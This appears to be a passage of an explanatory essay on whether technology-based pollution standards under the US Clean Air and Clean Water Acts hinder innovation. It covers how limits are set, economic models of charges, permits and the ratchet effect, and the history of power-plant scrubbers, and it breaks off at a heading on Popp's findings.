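# Do technology-based environmental standards hold back innovation? The evidence and its bearing on AI safety rules

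## How technology-based pollution standards are set

A technology-based standard is a pollution limit that a regulator derives from what a chosen control technology can achieve, rather than from how much pollution a river or a city's air can bear. The regulator determines what a well-equipped plant in the industry can manage and holds other plants to that. Two American statutes, the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, use this method heavily, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers both with the states. Colburn (2017), in *Technology-Based?*, counts more than a dozen such requirements in the two Acts.

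Economists have long objected that a rule based on today's best device gives people little reason to invent a better one. Colburn thinks research has never rigorously settled whether these policies improve technology. Legislators drafting AI safety rules face a similar choice between requiring a particular technique and requiring a result, so experience with pollution rules is somewhat relevant to them. How relevant depends on what the pollution rules require, which people often misdescribe.

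Congress first tried basing standards on how much pollution was safe. Under federal water law before 1972, states were supposed to set the level of pollution that would be safe for drinking, fishing or boating. According to McCubbin (2006), *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, this failed because few states adopted the standards, and regulators could act against a factory only by proving that it was causing the violation. The approach also failed for toxic air pollutants. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, note that EPA issued standards for only seven substances in two decades before Congress switched it to technology-based limits in 1990. To set such a limit, EPA has to show that the equipment works and that the industry can afford it, but does not have to prove harm.

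### One plant under three kinds of rule

A hypothetical coal-fired power plant burns 35 trillion British thermal units (Btu) of coal a year. The coal releases 5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, so without controls the plant emits 87,500 tons a year.

A design standard specifies the equipment that a plant's owner must install and keep running, such as a scrubber, which washes sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust gas. Even if the owner later finds a supply of coal with almost no sulphur, they must still install the scrubber.

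A performance standard specifies the result a polluter must achieve. From 1971 the national limit for new coal plants was 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, which would allow this plant 21,000 tons a year. The owner can meet the limit by building a scrubber that removes 76% of the sulphur dioxide, buying cleaner coal, or combining the two. The regulator set the limit by studying what a particular piece of equipment, called the reference technology, achieves, but the owner doesn't have to buy that equipment.

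Emissions pricing puts a cost on every ton emitted, through a charge or through tradable permits under a cap. Popp (2001) reports in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that the first phase of the American sulphur dioxide market gave plants permits for 2.5 pounds per million Btu. Our plant would get permits for 43,750 tons. The owner could sell permits for 22,750 tons if the plant cut its emissions to 21,000 tons, but would have to buy permits for another 43,750 tons if it did nothing.

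Even specialists can confuse a mandated technology with a reference technology. Popp writes that plants before 1990 had to use the best available technology, often a scrubber. McCubbin describes technology-based standards as requiring firms to cut their releases "by using particular pollution control technologies". Yet Congress expressly barred EPA from making a new plant install any particular system to meet the main air standards, and Colburn observes that technology-based standards are overwhelmingly performance standards. The difference matters because findings about rules that name a device apply to rules that set a number only if the number in practice forces firms to use a particular device. EPA's 1979 rule for new coal plants, for example, required a percentage cut that in practice meant a scrubber.

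### From a device to a number under the Clean Air Act

The clearest example is new source performance standards (NSPS), which EPA sets under section 111 of the Clean Air Act (*Standards of performance for new stationary sources* in the U.S. Code). EPA first lists a category of plant, such as cement kilns or coal-fired boilers, that contributes significantly to dangerous air pollution. Within a year it proposes limits and takes comments, and it has another year to issue the final limits. To set a limit, EPA picks the best system of emission reduction that it judges "adequately demonstrated", after considering cost, energy use and any harm by routes other than air. It then works out the emission rate that a plant can achieve with that system. That rate becomes the legal limit, while the system is described only in the supporting documents.

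Regulators usually build some margin into the rate. If engineers tested four plants with the chosen device and found averages between 0.7 and 0.9 pounds per million Btu, with bad weeks at 1.1, a limit of 0.7 would put well-run plants in violation for much of the year. The regulator would more likely settle near 1.2, and any firm that bought the same device could then expect to comply. As Popp points out, a firm that reached 0.5 with better technology would get no reward for the difference.

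Technology can count as "adequately demonstrated" even if no existing plant of the regulated type meets the limit, according to court rulings summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2014). EPA can extrapolate, for example from a pilot plant or another industry, so the limit may be stricter than what existing plants achieve. EPA and the industry tend to litigate how much stricter it can be.

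The limit can also change, because EPA must review each standard at least every eight years unless it finds a review unnecessary. When EPA revises a standard, it must consider any reductions beyond the current limit that plants have achieved in practice. A state governor can require a revision by showing that a better technology has become available. These rules create the ratchet effect, in which a firm that proves it can do better may face a tighter limit, and so may prefer not to find out whether it can. Popp mentions the effect in a footnote but does not test it.

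NSPS act as a national minimum. Four other Clean Air Act standards apply on top of them or alongside them.

| Standard | Plants it covers | What fixes the limit | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available control technology (BACT) | Large new or modified plants in areas that meet national air-quality standards | The greatest reduction achievable at that plant | The permit agency weighs it case by case |
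| Lowest achievable emission rate (LAER) | Large new or modified plants in areas that fail those standards | The strictest limit in any state's plan, or the strictest that such plants achieve in practice | Almost none |
| Reasonably available control technology (RACT) | Existing plants in areas that fail those standards | Controls that are reasonably available | Controls must be economically feasible |
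| Maximum achievable control technology (MACT) | New and existing sources of hazardous air pollutants | At least what the best performers achieve | None up to that level; EPA weighs it for anything stricter |

Despite its name, best available control technology (BACT) is a numerical limit, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of the Act calls "an emission limitation". The permit agency sets the limit plant by plant, and it may never be looser than the new source performance standard (NSPS). State agencies make most of these decisions, though EPA can override them.

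EPA changed the method for setting BACT in 1987, in the middle of the period that Popp's data cover. *Transmittal of Background Statement on "Top-Down" Best Available Control Technology (BACT)* (Calcagni, 1989) gives the agency's reasons. Under guidelines from 1978, an applicant worked from the bottom up, proposing a level of control and explaining why anything stricter would be unreasonable. An EPA task force reviewed several years of permits and found that many applicants proposed something at or near the NSPS, the minimum allowed, and hardly looked at stricter options. The states usually accepted these proposals with little analysis of their own.

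In December 1987 EPA's head of air programmes announced a set of reforms in *Improving New Source Review (NSR) Implementation* (Potter, 1987), one of which reversed the order in which control options are considered. Michigan DEQ's guide, *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis*, divides this top-down method into five steps: identify every control technology, eliminate the technically infeasible ones, rank the rest by effectiveness, evaluate them from the top, and select one. Suppose the options remove 95%, 90% and 70% of a pollutant. The applicant starts at 95%. If it shows with figures that the site cannot supply the water this device needs, it moves down to 90%. If nothing rules that out, the permit sets an emission limit that matches 90% removal, and the 70% device is never evaluated. A bare claim that the top option is too costly does not suffice, according to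 Calcagni, and a limit that a plant elsewhere has had to accept as the lowest achievable emission rate (LAER) counts as available even if few plants have tried it.

Calcagni insisted that the top-down method did not change the law and that the "sharp statutory distinction" between BACT and LAER survived. Popp, drawing on a legal handbook, concludes that the method made the two similar. Calcagni had a reason to downplay the change, since a new legal duty would have required a formal rulemaking and EPA had not held one. Formally, though, the two standards still differ. An applicant can get the top option ruled out under BACT because of its cost, whereas under LAER cost counts only if it would stop the plant from operating at all.

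The system's most important feature for innovation is probably that past permits affect later ones. The EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)* is a public database of past permits, searchable by pollutant, process and control method. Once one plant accepts a stricter limit, later applicants with similar plants have to match it or argue that it shouldn't apply to them. Calcagni presented this as a way to spread effective controls, and it does open a market for a company that makes a better device. But it also raises the starting point for the next permit of the plant owner who tries the device first.

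MACT standards are based on the emissions performance that plants in an industry already achieve. Under the U.S. Code (2014), a new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five where the category has fewer than 30 plants. In an industry with 50 kilns, the average of the six cleanest sets the floor for the other 44. A federal appeals court, in an opinion on FindLaw, confirmed that these floors apply without regard to cost. For categories of 30 or more plants, Congress has EPA leave out of the average any plant that has only very recently reached the LAER level, so an early adopter's new equipment does not immediately tighten the rule for its competitors.

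### Discharges to water, and the European version

Under the Clean Water Act, EPA sets national discharge limits, called effluent guidelines, for one industry at a time, and permit writers include them in each plant's permit. A plant's limits depend on the pollutant, whether the plant is new, and where it discharges its wastewater.

Best practicable control technology (BPT) came first and applies to existing plants. EPA bases it on the average of the best performers and compares the total cost with the benefit of the cleaner discharge. For conventional pollutants, such as suspended solids, oil and grease, and waste that uses up oxygen in the water, EPA can set stricter limits under best conventional pollutant control technology (BCT), but only where the extra cost per pound is reasonable compared with what municipal sewage works pay. Toxic and non-conventional pollutants fall under best available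 technology economically achievable (BAT). EPA can base BAT on a single outstanding plant, and must consider cost but need not formally weigh it against benefits. New plants meet new source performance standards, which are based on the best demonstrated technology, on the reasoning that much of a plant's pollution can be avoided at the design stage. Plants that discharge into a municipal sewer meet pretreatment standards, which target pollutants that would pass through the sewage works untreated or disrupt its operation.

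EPA's calculation is more explicit for water than for air. EPA divides the industry into subcategories, samples the wastewater of plants that run the reference technology well, and calculates a long-term average. It then multiplies that average by a factor for normal day-to-day variation, typically chosen so that 99% of daily readings at a well-run plant would fall under the daily limit. If the average for a metal is 1 milligram per litre and the factor is 2, the daily limit is 2 milligrams per litre. If the model plant uses 500 litres of water per tonne of product, EPA can restate the limit as 1 gram of metal per tonne. A plant can meet that limit with a better filter or by using less water at the same concentration, but diluting the waste doesn't help.

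This process looks mechanical, but McCubbin argues that courts have been wrong to treat it that way. After studying more than 100 BAT and MACT regulations, McCubbin concludes that EPA does weigh the toxicity of pollutants and the benefits of removing them, though with simpler measures than a health-based rule would use. That also seems logical, because EPA can hardly call a device "available" at a given price without some view of whether its results are worth the price. An inventor therefore cannot count on a cleaner device becoming the new reference, since EPA may well reject one that removes slightly more pollution at three times the cost.

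The European Union sets limits for large industrial plants in much the same way. Under its Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, officials, industry and environmental groups exchange data on each sector and draw up reference documents that describe the "best available techniques" and the range of emissions that plants using them achieve. National authorities must then write permits that keep emissions within that range, but the directive forbids them to prescribe a specific technology. Existing plants normally have four years to comply after the EU publishes new conclusions for their sector.

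### When EPA may prescribe the equipment

Some pollution does not come out of a pipe, such as dust blowing off a storage pile or gas leaking from valves. For these cases, Section 111(h) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA replace a numerical limit with a design, equipment, work-practice or operational standard if it finds a numerical limit "not feasible". Congress defined that phrase narrowly. It applies only when the pollutant cannot be routed through a stack or duct, when a law forbids doing so, or when measurement is impracticable for technological or economic reasons.

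Congress attached conditions that keep the required method from becoming fixed. Anyone who proves that another method cuts emissions at least as much has a right to use that method, and EPA must return to a numerical standard as soon as one becomes feasible. Still, a firm with a new idea has to persuade EPA before it can rely on the idea, whereas under a numerical limit it only has to pass the emissions test.

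The 1990 law on coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, combined the two forms. Congress capped leaks directly at 8% of doors, 1% of lids and 5% of the pipes that carry off the gas, and limited visible emissions to 16 seconds each time workers load an oven. It also told EPA to write work-practice rules for cleaning the doors and, if the method proved effective and achievable, for sealing them with sodium silicate. For new ovens, Congress named one commercial design for EPA to evaluate as a basis for the standard, but did not require steelmakers to build it.

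### Why firms buy the reference technology anyway

If a standard leaves the method open, we would expect owners to look for the cheapest adequate way to comply. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) report in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that the legal scholar David Driesen thinks ordinary regulation encourages this, because the threat of a penalty is itself an economic incentive and a firm profits by complying as cheaply as it can. But owners also have some practical reasons to buy the technology the regulator had in mind.

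Legal certainty is one reason owners choose the reference technology. It is unlawful to run a new plant above its limit, and EPA has already put on record that the reference technology meets it. An owner who chooses something else takes on the risk that it falls short. If an untried device saves $10 million at the outset, but its failure would mean spending $60 million on the standard equipment, choosing it saves money on average only if the chance of failure is below one in six. Fines or lost output would lower that threshold.

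The permit process also encourages plants to use familiar devices. Permit writers compare each application with earlier permits and ask fewer questions about a device they know. They are more likely to request test data for an unfamiliar one, and a delay of some months on a large plant can easily cancel out the savings from using it.

Vendor guarantees also favour proven equipment. The maker of an established scrubber will typically guarantee a removal rate by contract and pay if the unit misses it. A newcomer without an operating record has trouble offering the same guarantee, and lenders take this into account. Congress recognised the problem in the coke-oven provisions, where it told EPA to consider "reasonable commercial warranties" for doors before requiring a new way to seal them. It also offered time-limited waivers for innovative systems under section 111, in effect acknowledging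 that the ordinary rules make owners cautious about trying them.

These are reasons to expect firms to cluster around the reference technology, and they should matter most where plants are expensive and failures are hard to undo. Driesen's argument looks stronger where a firm can try a new process cheaply on one production line.

### Four things that studies call innovation

Taylor and colleagues treat innovation as a set of overlapping activities: invention, adoption, diffusion and learning by doing. Invention is the creation of a new device or process, such as a reagent for scrubbers. Adoption is a user's decision to use it, as when a first power company builds a scrubber that runs on the reagent. Diffusion is its spread to other plants. Learning by doing is the improvement that comes from running the equipment, as when operators find out how to stop scale from blocking the pipes. Each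 activity feeds the others. For example, inventors work on problems that operators report.

Researchers use different data to measure different parts of innovation. Patents mainly measure invention, though Taylor and colleagues note that they also relate to adoption and diffusion, because inventors usually file when they expect to sell. Records of installed equipment measure adoption and diffusion. Falling costs from one generation of units to the next may reflect learning by doing, new inventions or both. Two studies of the same rule can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. For example, the top-down BACT method could speed the diffusion of the best existing device while giving inventors little reason to improve on it.

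Popp distinguishes inventions that make a scrubber cheaper from those that make it remove more pollution. Under a fixed limit, a firm gains from a cheaper scrubber but not from one that beats the limit, so patent counts could stay high while removal rates do not improve. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure because some patents are worth a great deal and others almost nothing. Popp therefore reads the results as the effect of an average patent, not of any particular invention.

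## What economic theory predicts about innovation

Popp set out to test a simple theory that economists have been developing since about 1970. They work out how much a firm would save by finding a better way to cut its pollution, and compare that saving under different kinds of rule. The more a firm would save, the stronger its reason to invent or buy the better method. Most concluded that a price on emissions gives firms a stronger reason to do so than a fixed limit does. That holds in the simplest case but fails in several others.

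### One firm under a limit and under a charge

Suppose a firm emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and cutting *a* tonnes costs it *a*² dollars a year. Cutting 10 tonnes costs 100 dollars and cutting 50 costs 2,500 dollars. Each tonne costs more to cut than the one before. Economists call the cost of cutting one more tonne the marginal abatement cost, which here is 2*a*.

The regulator can require the firm to cut 50 tonnes or charge it 100 for every tonne it emits. Under the charge, the firm also cuts 50 tonnes, because beyond that each tonne would cost more than 100 to cut. Pollution is therefore the same at first under both rules, but the charged firm also pays 5,000 for the 50 tonnes it still emits.

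Suppose the firm finds a method that lowers the cost to 0.625*a*². Under the standard, it still cuts 50 tonnes and spends 1,562.5, so it saves 937.5. Under the charge, it now cuts 80 tonnes, because each of the extra 30 costs less to cut than the charge. It spends 4,000 on abatement and 2,000 on the charge, against 7,500 in total before, so it saves 1,500. The saving is 562.5 larger under the charge because the extra 30 tonnes cost 2,437.5 to cut and would have cost 3,000 in charges.

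If the rule requires the old device, the new method saves the firm nothing, because the firm still has to run the device and pay 2,500. Only a cheaper version of that device would reduce its cost.

Richard Zerbe used a graph to compare a charge with a limit in 1970. Magat (1979), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Innovation*, reproduced the graph and objected to it. After the innovation, the firm under the charge emits 20 tonnes and the firm under the limit emits 50, so Magat thought it misleading to keep calling the rules equivalent. To keep emissions at 50 tonnes, the regulator would have to lower the charge to 62.5. Magat proved that a charge adjusted this way induces the same rate and kind of technical advance as the limit, provided no firm expects its own invention to change the charge. Popp cites Magat's earlier model among those that show the advantage of market-based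 rules, but Magat concluded that the model could not, in general, be used to rank a constant charge against a constant limit.

Magat also admitted that regulators were very unlikely to announce a schedule of charges that accounted for future inventions. Legislators tend to set a charge and leave it alone, so Zerbe's comparison may be closer to real laws.

All of this concerns limits that the regulator sets without reference to a particular technology. Magat conjectured that technology-based standards were worse for innovation, though his model did not prove it. One reason was that firms are less likely to be fined for missing the limit with the specified equipment than with something they considered cleaner, so in practice a numerical limit can work much like a rule that names a device. Regulators also often change a standard between proposal and final version, which gives firms a reason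 to delay development.

Magat could think of only one way in which technology-based standards encourage invention: if the regulator requires an industry to use a new device, the inventor gets a large market. But the regulator may be slow to act. In 1971 California gave its air board the power to require devices that reduce nitrogen oxides from older cars, and two companies, Dana and Echlin, then developed such devices. The board approved them but had not started the programme by 1974, and the companies claimed losses of $9 million and $4.7 million. Magat expected technology-based standards to spread existing inventions faster but lead to fewer new ones. The choice between the two kinds of standard would then depend on which effect is larger, and theory alone cannot settle that.

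### The ratchet effect

Suppose the regulator sees that the firm can now cut 80 tonnes and makes that the new standard. The firm then pays 4,000 a year, up from 2,500 before the invention, so it would have been better off keeping the old method. This is the ratchet effect. Magat described a version in which the regulator makes the inventor use the new technology early in all its plants, including the old ones.

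The effect depends on whether the firm's own discovery causes the tightening. If the standard were going to move to 80 tonnes anyway, the old method would cost 6,400 and the new one would save 2,400, more than it saves under the charge. A company that makes control equipment and emits nothing itself benefits from a tighter limit because it gains customers. The firm with the most to lose is one that expects to apply for several BACT permits, since its first result raises the starting point for the next.

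How a regulator responds to an innovation matters for charges and permits too. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) surveys models in which the regulator adjusts the policy after firms have invested. Kennedy and Laplante (1999) found that if there are only a few firms, and each extra tonne of emissions does more harm than the last, firms invest too much under an emissions tax and too little under permits. This is probably because each firm is big enough to affect the policy. A firm that adopts a cleaner method can lower the tax rate it faces, whereas under permits the regulator responds by withdrawing some of them. The problem disappears when there are many small firms.

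These models assume that the regulator knows enough to choose the right target. Marin (1991), in *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, pointed out that regulators typically choose emission targets fairly arbitrarily, because they do not know what abatement costs. This probably makes the ratchet worse, because a plant with unusually low emissions is then one of the regulator's few sources of information about what is achievable.

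### Permit prices fall as an innovation spreads

Paul Downing and Lawrence White in 1986, and Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince in 1989, were among the first to compare a range of policy instruments by how much they encourage innovation. Milliman and Prince ranked auctioned permits first, emission taxes and abatement subsidies second, and free permits and emission standards last. Jung and colleagues reached a similar ranking in 1996 but put free permits ahead of standards.

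The example shows where such a ranking comes from. If a regulator auctions permits for 50 tonnes per firm to many firms like ours, the permit price starts at 100, and each firm pays 7,500 for abatement and permits together. Once every firm has the new method, each still emits 50 tonnes because the number of permits has not changed, but the permit price falls to 62.5. Each firm's total bill falls to 4,687.5. The saving of 2,812.5 is nearly twice the saving under the charge, so auctioned permits appear to give the strongest incentive.

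Requate, who set out the mistake with Wolfram Unold in a 2003 paper, explains that it confuses the industry's saving with a firm's reason to adopt. If everyone else has adopted and the price is already 62.5, a firm that keeps the old method pays about 5,273. Most of the reduction in its bill came from other firms adopting. Adopting the method too would save it only about another 586, less than it would save under the fixed standard.

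Requate and Unold therefore worked out how many firms would adopt in equilibrium, given that each adoption lowers the price for everyone else. In the example, suppose the new method also has a fixed annual equipment cost.

| Yearly fixed cost of the new method | Standard: cut 50 tonnes | Tradable permits | Charge of 100 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All firms adopt | All firms adopt | All firms adopt |
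| 800 | All | About 62% | All |
| 1,000 | None | About 37% | All |
| 1,600 | None | None | None |

At a fixed cost of 800, the permit price falls to about 73 once 62% of firms have adopted, and the remaining firms then find it cheaper to buy permits than to install the equipment. Under the charge, every firm adopts because the charge does not fall as others do. Under the standard, identical firms all make the same decision, so they all adopt if the fixed cost is below 937.5 and none do if it is above. A standard can therefore lead to more or less adoption than permits, depending on the cost of the equipment, which contradicts the earlier papers' claim that standards always come last.

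More adoption is not always better, though, because firms under a fixed charge may install equipment that costs more than the extra reduction in emissions is worth. *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology*, an earlier paper by Requate and Unold, considers a regulator who commits to a total level of emissions before the new technology exists. It finds that firms then invest too much under taxes and too little under permits. If the regulator anticipates the technology or adjusts the policy correctly afterwards, taxes and permits perform almost equally.

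Adoption is also the same whether the regulator auctions the permits or gives them away, as long as firms cannot influence the price. A firm that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. Free permits make a firm richer, but they do not change what it saves by emitting one tonne less.

The falling price also qualifies Magat's result. If the regulator lowers the charge to 62.5 whatever our firm does, the new method saves the firm the same 586, compared with 937.5 under the standard. The two rules give nearly equal savings for very small improvements, but not for one this large.

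### Innovations that make further cuts more expensive

The example assumed that a better method makes every cut in emissions cheaper. That is reasonable for end-of-pipe technology such as a scrubber or a filter, which cleans the waste after the plant has made its product, but often not for a change in how the plant makes the product. Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008), in *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve*, compared four kinds of innovation and found that only the end-of-pipe kind lowers the cost of cutting the next tonne at every level of emissions. A process that emits less per unit of energy makes small cuts cheaper but deep cuts more expensive. Bauman, Lee and Seeley (2008), in *Does Technological Innovation Really Reduce Marginal Abatement Costs?*, independently reached similar results.

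Suppose our firm has no filter and can cut emissions only by producing less. Its profit from making *y* units is 200*y* − *y*², and each unit causes one tonne of emissions. With no limit on emissions it makes 100 units, and cutting *a* tonnes costs it *a*² in lost profit, as before. Now it finds a process that emits half a tonne per unit. At 20 tonnes of emissions, cutting one more tonne used to cost about 160 in lost profit. With the new process it costs about 240, because the firm has to make two fewer units to cut a tonne.

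Making the policy stricter raises the value of the new process up to a point, then lowers it. With no charge the process is worth nothing, because pollution is free. At a charge of 100 it is worth 3,125, and its value peaks at about 3,333 when the charge is 133. At 200 it is worth 2,500 and at 300 only 625, because the firm produces so little that a cleaner process hardly matters. At 400 the firm closes with either process. Tightening a cap on emissions has the same effect. The process is worth 2,500 if the cap is 50 tonnes, about 3,333 if it is 33, and 1,700 if it is 10.

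Perino and Requate (2012) showed in *Does more stringent environmental regulation induce or reduce technology adoption?* that adoption follows this pattern, first rising and then falling as policy gets stricter, whenever emissions are proportional to output and the new technology reduces emissions per unit. They add that the best possible policy would produce the same pattern, so it is not a failure of policy.

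Calel (2011) notes in *Market-based instruments and technology choices* that the classic argument that a higher emissions price always strengthens the incentive to innovate was about end-of-pipe equipment such as sulphur scrubbers. Calel thought it made a weak case for carbon prices, because few end-of-pipe technologies for carbon were close to market. For innovations that improve efficiency, a lower emissions price may sometimes give a stronger incentive. Power plants under the sulphur rules fit the classic argument fairly well, but a chemical works that redesigns a reaction to produce less waste does not.

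American limits also usually cap a rate, such as pounds per million Btu, rather than total tonnes. Juan-Pablo Montero compared the two in 2002, and Requate summarises the results. If firms have no market power, a cap on total emissions and tradable permits give the same incentive to innovate, and a rate limit gives a weaker one. If a few firms dominate the market, a rate limit can give a stronger or weaker incentive than the others. Joel Bruneau disputed the first result, arguing that rate limits can give a stronger incentive than permits even under perfect competition. Requate was not convinced, because Bruneau did not work out the market equilibrium. The theory is therefore especially unsettled on rate limits, the kind that regulators use most.

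### Equipment suppliers and enforcement

We have assumed so far that the firm keeps whatever it saves. In practice, power companies buy scrubbers from specialist manufacturers, which may keep the gain themselves. Bellas, Finney and Lange (2011), in *Technological Advance in Cooling Systems at U.S. Power Plants*, describe a 2005 result by Maia David and Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné: under a technology standard, a monopoly supplier captures the entire gain, so the cost to the polluting firm does not fall over time.

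In the example, a sole supplier of the new method could charge nearly 937.5 a year for it, and the firm would still buy. The firm's costs would hardly change even though the technology had improved a lot, and the incentive to innovate would lie with the supplier. This makes studies that find flat prices for control equipment harder to interpret, because prices could be flat either because nobody invented anything or because manufacturers raised their margins. Competition between suppliers would pass some of the gain on to the plants.

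Most of these models also assume that firms obey the rules, which Magat called a heroic assumption. *Environmental Policy Instruments* compares firms' incentives to invest when some firms cheat. Under emission taxes, the incentive is the same as with full compliance. Under standards, cheating can strengthen the incentive, given certain assumptions. Under permits, cheating weakens it only if enough firms cheat to lower the permit price.

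### The argument among lawyers

Legal scholars have argued over the same question with less mathematics and more attention to how agencies work. Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made the best-known attack on BAT in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1985. They argued that uniform requirements waste money because the cost of cutting pollution varies greatly between plants, and that stricter rules for new plants penalise industries that are investing. They also thought BAT gave firms little reason to develop anything better than the established controls. They proposed replacing BAT with permits that firms could buy at auction and trade.

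Howard Latin defended uniform standards in the same volume of the journal, objecting mainly that critics compared real standards with ideal alternatives. Latin argued that regulators rarely have the information to tailor rules to each plant or to set the right price, and that industry can challenge every extra calculation in court. Uniform standards are cheaper to write, more predictable and easier to enforce. Wendy Wagner's *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000) similarly argued that these rules had worked where more ambitious approaches had stalled.

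Latin and Wagner were mostly defending the standards as a way to reduce pollution, not to encourage invention. But their argument also applies to the incentive to innovate, because a rule can't reward anyone until it is in force. If a standard takes effect five years before a charge would have, the innovator in the example has already saved about 4,700 by the time the charge begins. The charge is worth 562.5 more each year, so it takes more than eight years to catch up.

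David Driesen disputed the economists' comparison itself. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, part of his argument is that emissions trading probably weakens the net incentive to innovate. Trading rewards plants with low costs for cutting more than the standard would have required, but it also lets plants with high costs cut less by the same amount. The plants with the highest costs often have the most to gain from a better method, and trading lets them buy permits instead of looking for one.

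Suppose half the plants in a region can each cut *a* tonnes at a cost of *a*², and the other half at a cost of 4*a*². A limit makes every plant cut 50 tonnes. Under permit trading with the same total cut, each low-cost plant cuts 80 tonnes, each high-cost plant cuts 20, and permits cost 160 each. Now suppose one plant of each kind finds a device that lowers its costs by a fifth, and that these two plants are too few to change the permit price.

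| Yearly saving from the device | Limit | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost plant | 500 | 1,600 |
| High-cost plant | 2,000 | 400 |
| Both together | 2,500 | 2,000 |

Driesen's point holds here because the high-cost plant loses more incentive than the low-cost plant gains, but it does not hold in every case. If both plants could cut *a* tonnes for *a*², their total saving would be 1,250 under trading and 1,000 under the limit. An economist could also reply that trading weakens the incentive partly by lowering the cost of control, from 12,500 to 8,000 for each pair of plants, which leaves less for an inventor to save.

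Driesen also denied that emissions trading gives firms a more continuous incentive to innovate than ordinary regulation does. If the economy grows, a fixed number of permits pushes firms to find new methods, but so does an ordinary rule that forbids additional emissions.

Trading does change which inventions are worth having. The low-cost plant above would benefit from equipment that can cut 100 tonnes instead of 80, since it can sell every extra tonne it cuts. Under the limit, neither plant would benefit from such equipment. Popp tested this prediction on scrubbers by comparing the effects of patents granted before 1990 with those of patents granted during the 1990s.

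## Patents and performance of power-plant scrubbers

Most scrubbers use limestone mixed with water to bind sulphur dioxide. London had power stations with scrubbers from 1926, but when EPA set its first sulphur limit for new coal plants in 1971, American power companies had only three scrubbers in commercial use. Over the next 25 years American plants faced a limit they could meet by switching to lower-sulphur coal, then a rule that in effect required a scrubber, then a market in emission permits. Popp studied how inventors responded, as did Taylor and colleagues, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

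### The 1971 limit and the first scrubbers

The 1971 limit of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu was about 75% below what the average plant then emitted (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004, *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*). Plants could still meet it without a scrubber by burning low-sulphur coal. In a doctoral thesis on the history of scrubbers, *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities*, Taylor (2001) estimates that only about a tenth of the coal-fired boilers that started up between 1973 and 1976 came with a scrubber. Some of those boilers were probably under construction before the limit took effect, so the figure is an imperfect measure of how companies responded to it.

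Of the scrubbers that started up between 1973 and 1976, 72% were fitted to existing plants, which the national limit did not cover, even though fitting one to an old plant cost 25–30% more. State rules were the main reason. The 1970 Act made each state draw up a plan to meet national air-quality standards, and almost every plan required continuous cuts in emissions. Power companies had hoped to use measures such as cutting output when the air was bad, and they fought the plans up to the Supreme Court, where they lost in 1976.

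The early scrubbers worked badly. Minerals built up inside them, and Taylor and colleagues report that crews sometimes had to clear the blockage with jackhammers or dynamite after a few days of operation. One utility regularly took part of its scrubber out of service and needed about forty people on a shift to repair it within a day.

These failures were a legal problem for EPA, because power companies had sued, arguing that scrubbers were not "adequately demonstrated". So EPA paid for research itself, funding three test scrubbers in 1972 at a plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company. Federal spending on sulphur control peaked in 1975. By 1976 a typical scrubber ran for 80–95% of the hours that its boiler did.

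### The coal industry and the 1979 rule

In 1977 Congress told EPA to write a new limit for new plants, based on the percentage by which a plant cut its emissions below what it would emit without controls. According to Taylor, who relies largely on Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's 1981 book about the episode, an unlikely alliance of environmental groups and coal companies backed the change. The environmental groups wanted new plants to emit less than 1.2 pounds. The coal companies were happy with 1.2 pounds but wanted plants to reach it with scrubbers, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to switch to low-sulphur coal from the West. Popp likewise says the purpose was to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal.

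EPA's staff disagreed about how strict the percentage should be. One office wanted every new plant to remove 90%, the most the best scrubbers could then achieve. Another, supported by the Department of Energy, wanted to let some plants remove less, which would reduce running costs. By January 1979 the second office favoured a simple emissions ceiling of 0.55 pounds per million Btu. No coal was clean enough to meet that ceiling untreated, so every plant would have needed some kind of control, but owners could have chosen which kind.

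The National Coal Association objected that the ceiling would rule out 75–100% of the coal mined in Ohio, Illinois, Indiana and parts of West Virginia and Kentucky. Its estimate assumed that scrubbers would remove 85%, which would bar plants from using coal that released more than about 3.7 pounds. The estimate also left out the main eastern areas that mined low-sulphur coal. But EPA's administrator could not ignore the complaint, because the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, came from West Virginia.

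EPA found a compromise in the dry scrubber, which sprays lime into the gas and leaves a dry waste. Research suggested it was cheaper than a wet scrubber for removing 70% or less. The final rule of June 1979 required a plant either to remove 90% and emit no more than 1.2 pounds, or to remove at least 70% and emit no more than 0.6 pounds. The table shows what the two rules required for different coals.

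| Sulphur dioxide the coal would release untreated (pounds per million Btu) | Removal needed under the 1971 limit | Removal needed under the 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 88% |
| 8 | 85% | 90% |

The rule did reduce pollution. The plant from the first section, which burns 5-pound coal, could now emit 10,500 tons a year, half of what the 1971 limit allowed. But the rule also removed the reward for choosing cleaner coal. A plant that burned 1-pound coal without a scrubber would emit 1 pound, and a plant that scrubbed 90% from 8-pound coal would emit 0.8, but only the plant with the scrubber would be legal.

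Scrubber makers sold fewer units under the rule than they had hoped. It applied only to new and heavily modified plants, so power companies kept their old ones running. The American scrubber market grew until 1983 and then shrank.

### What Popp found in 180 scrubbers

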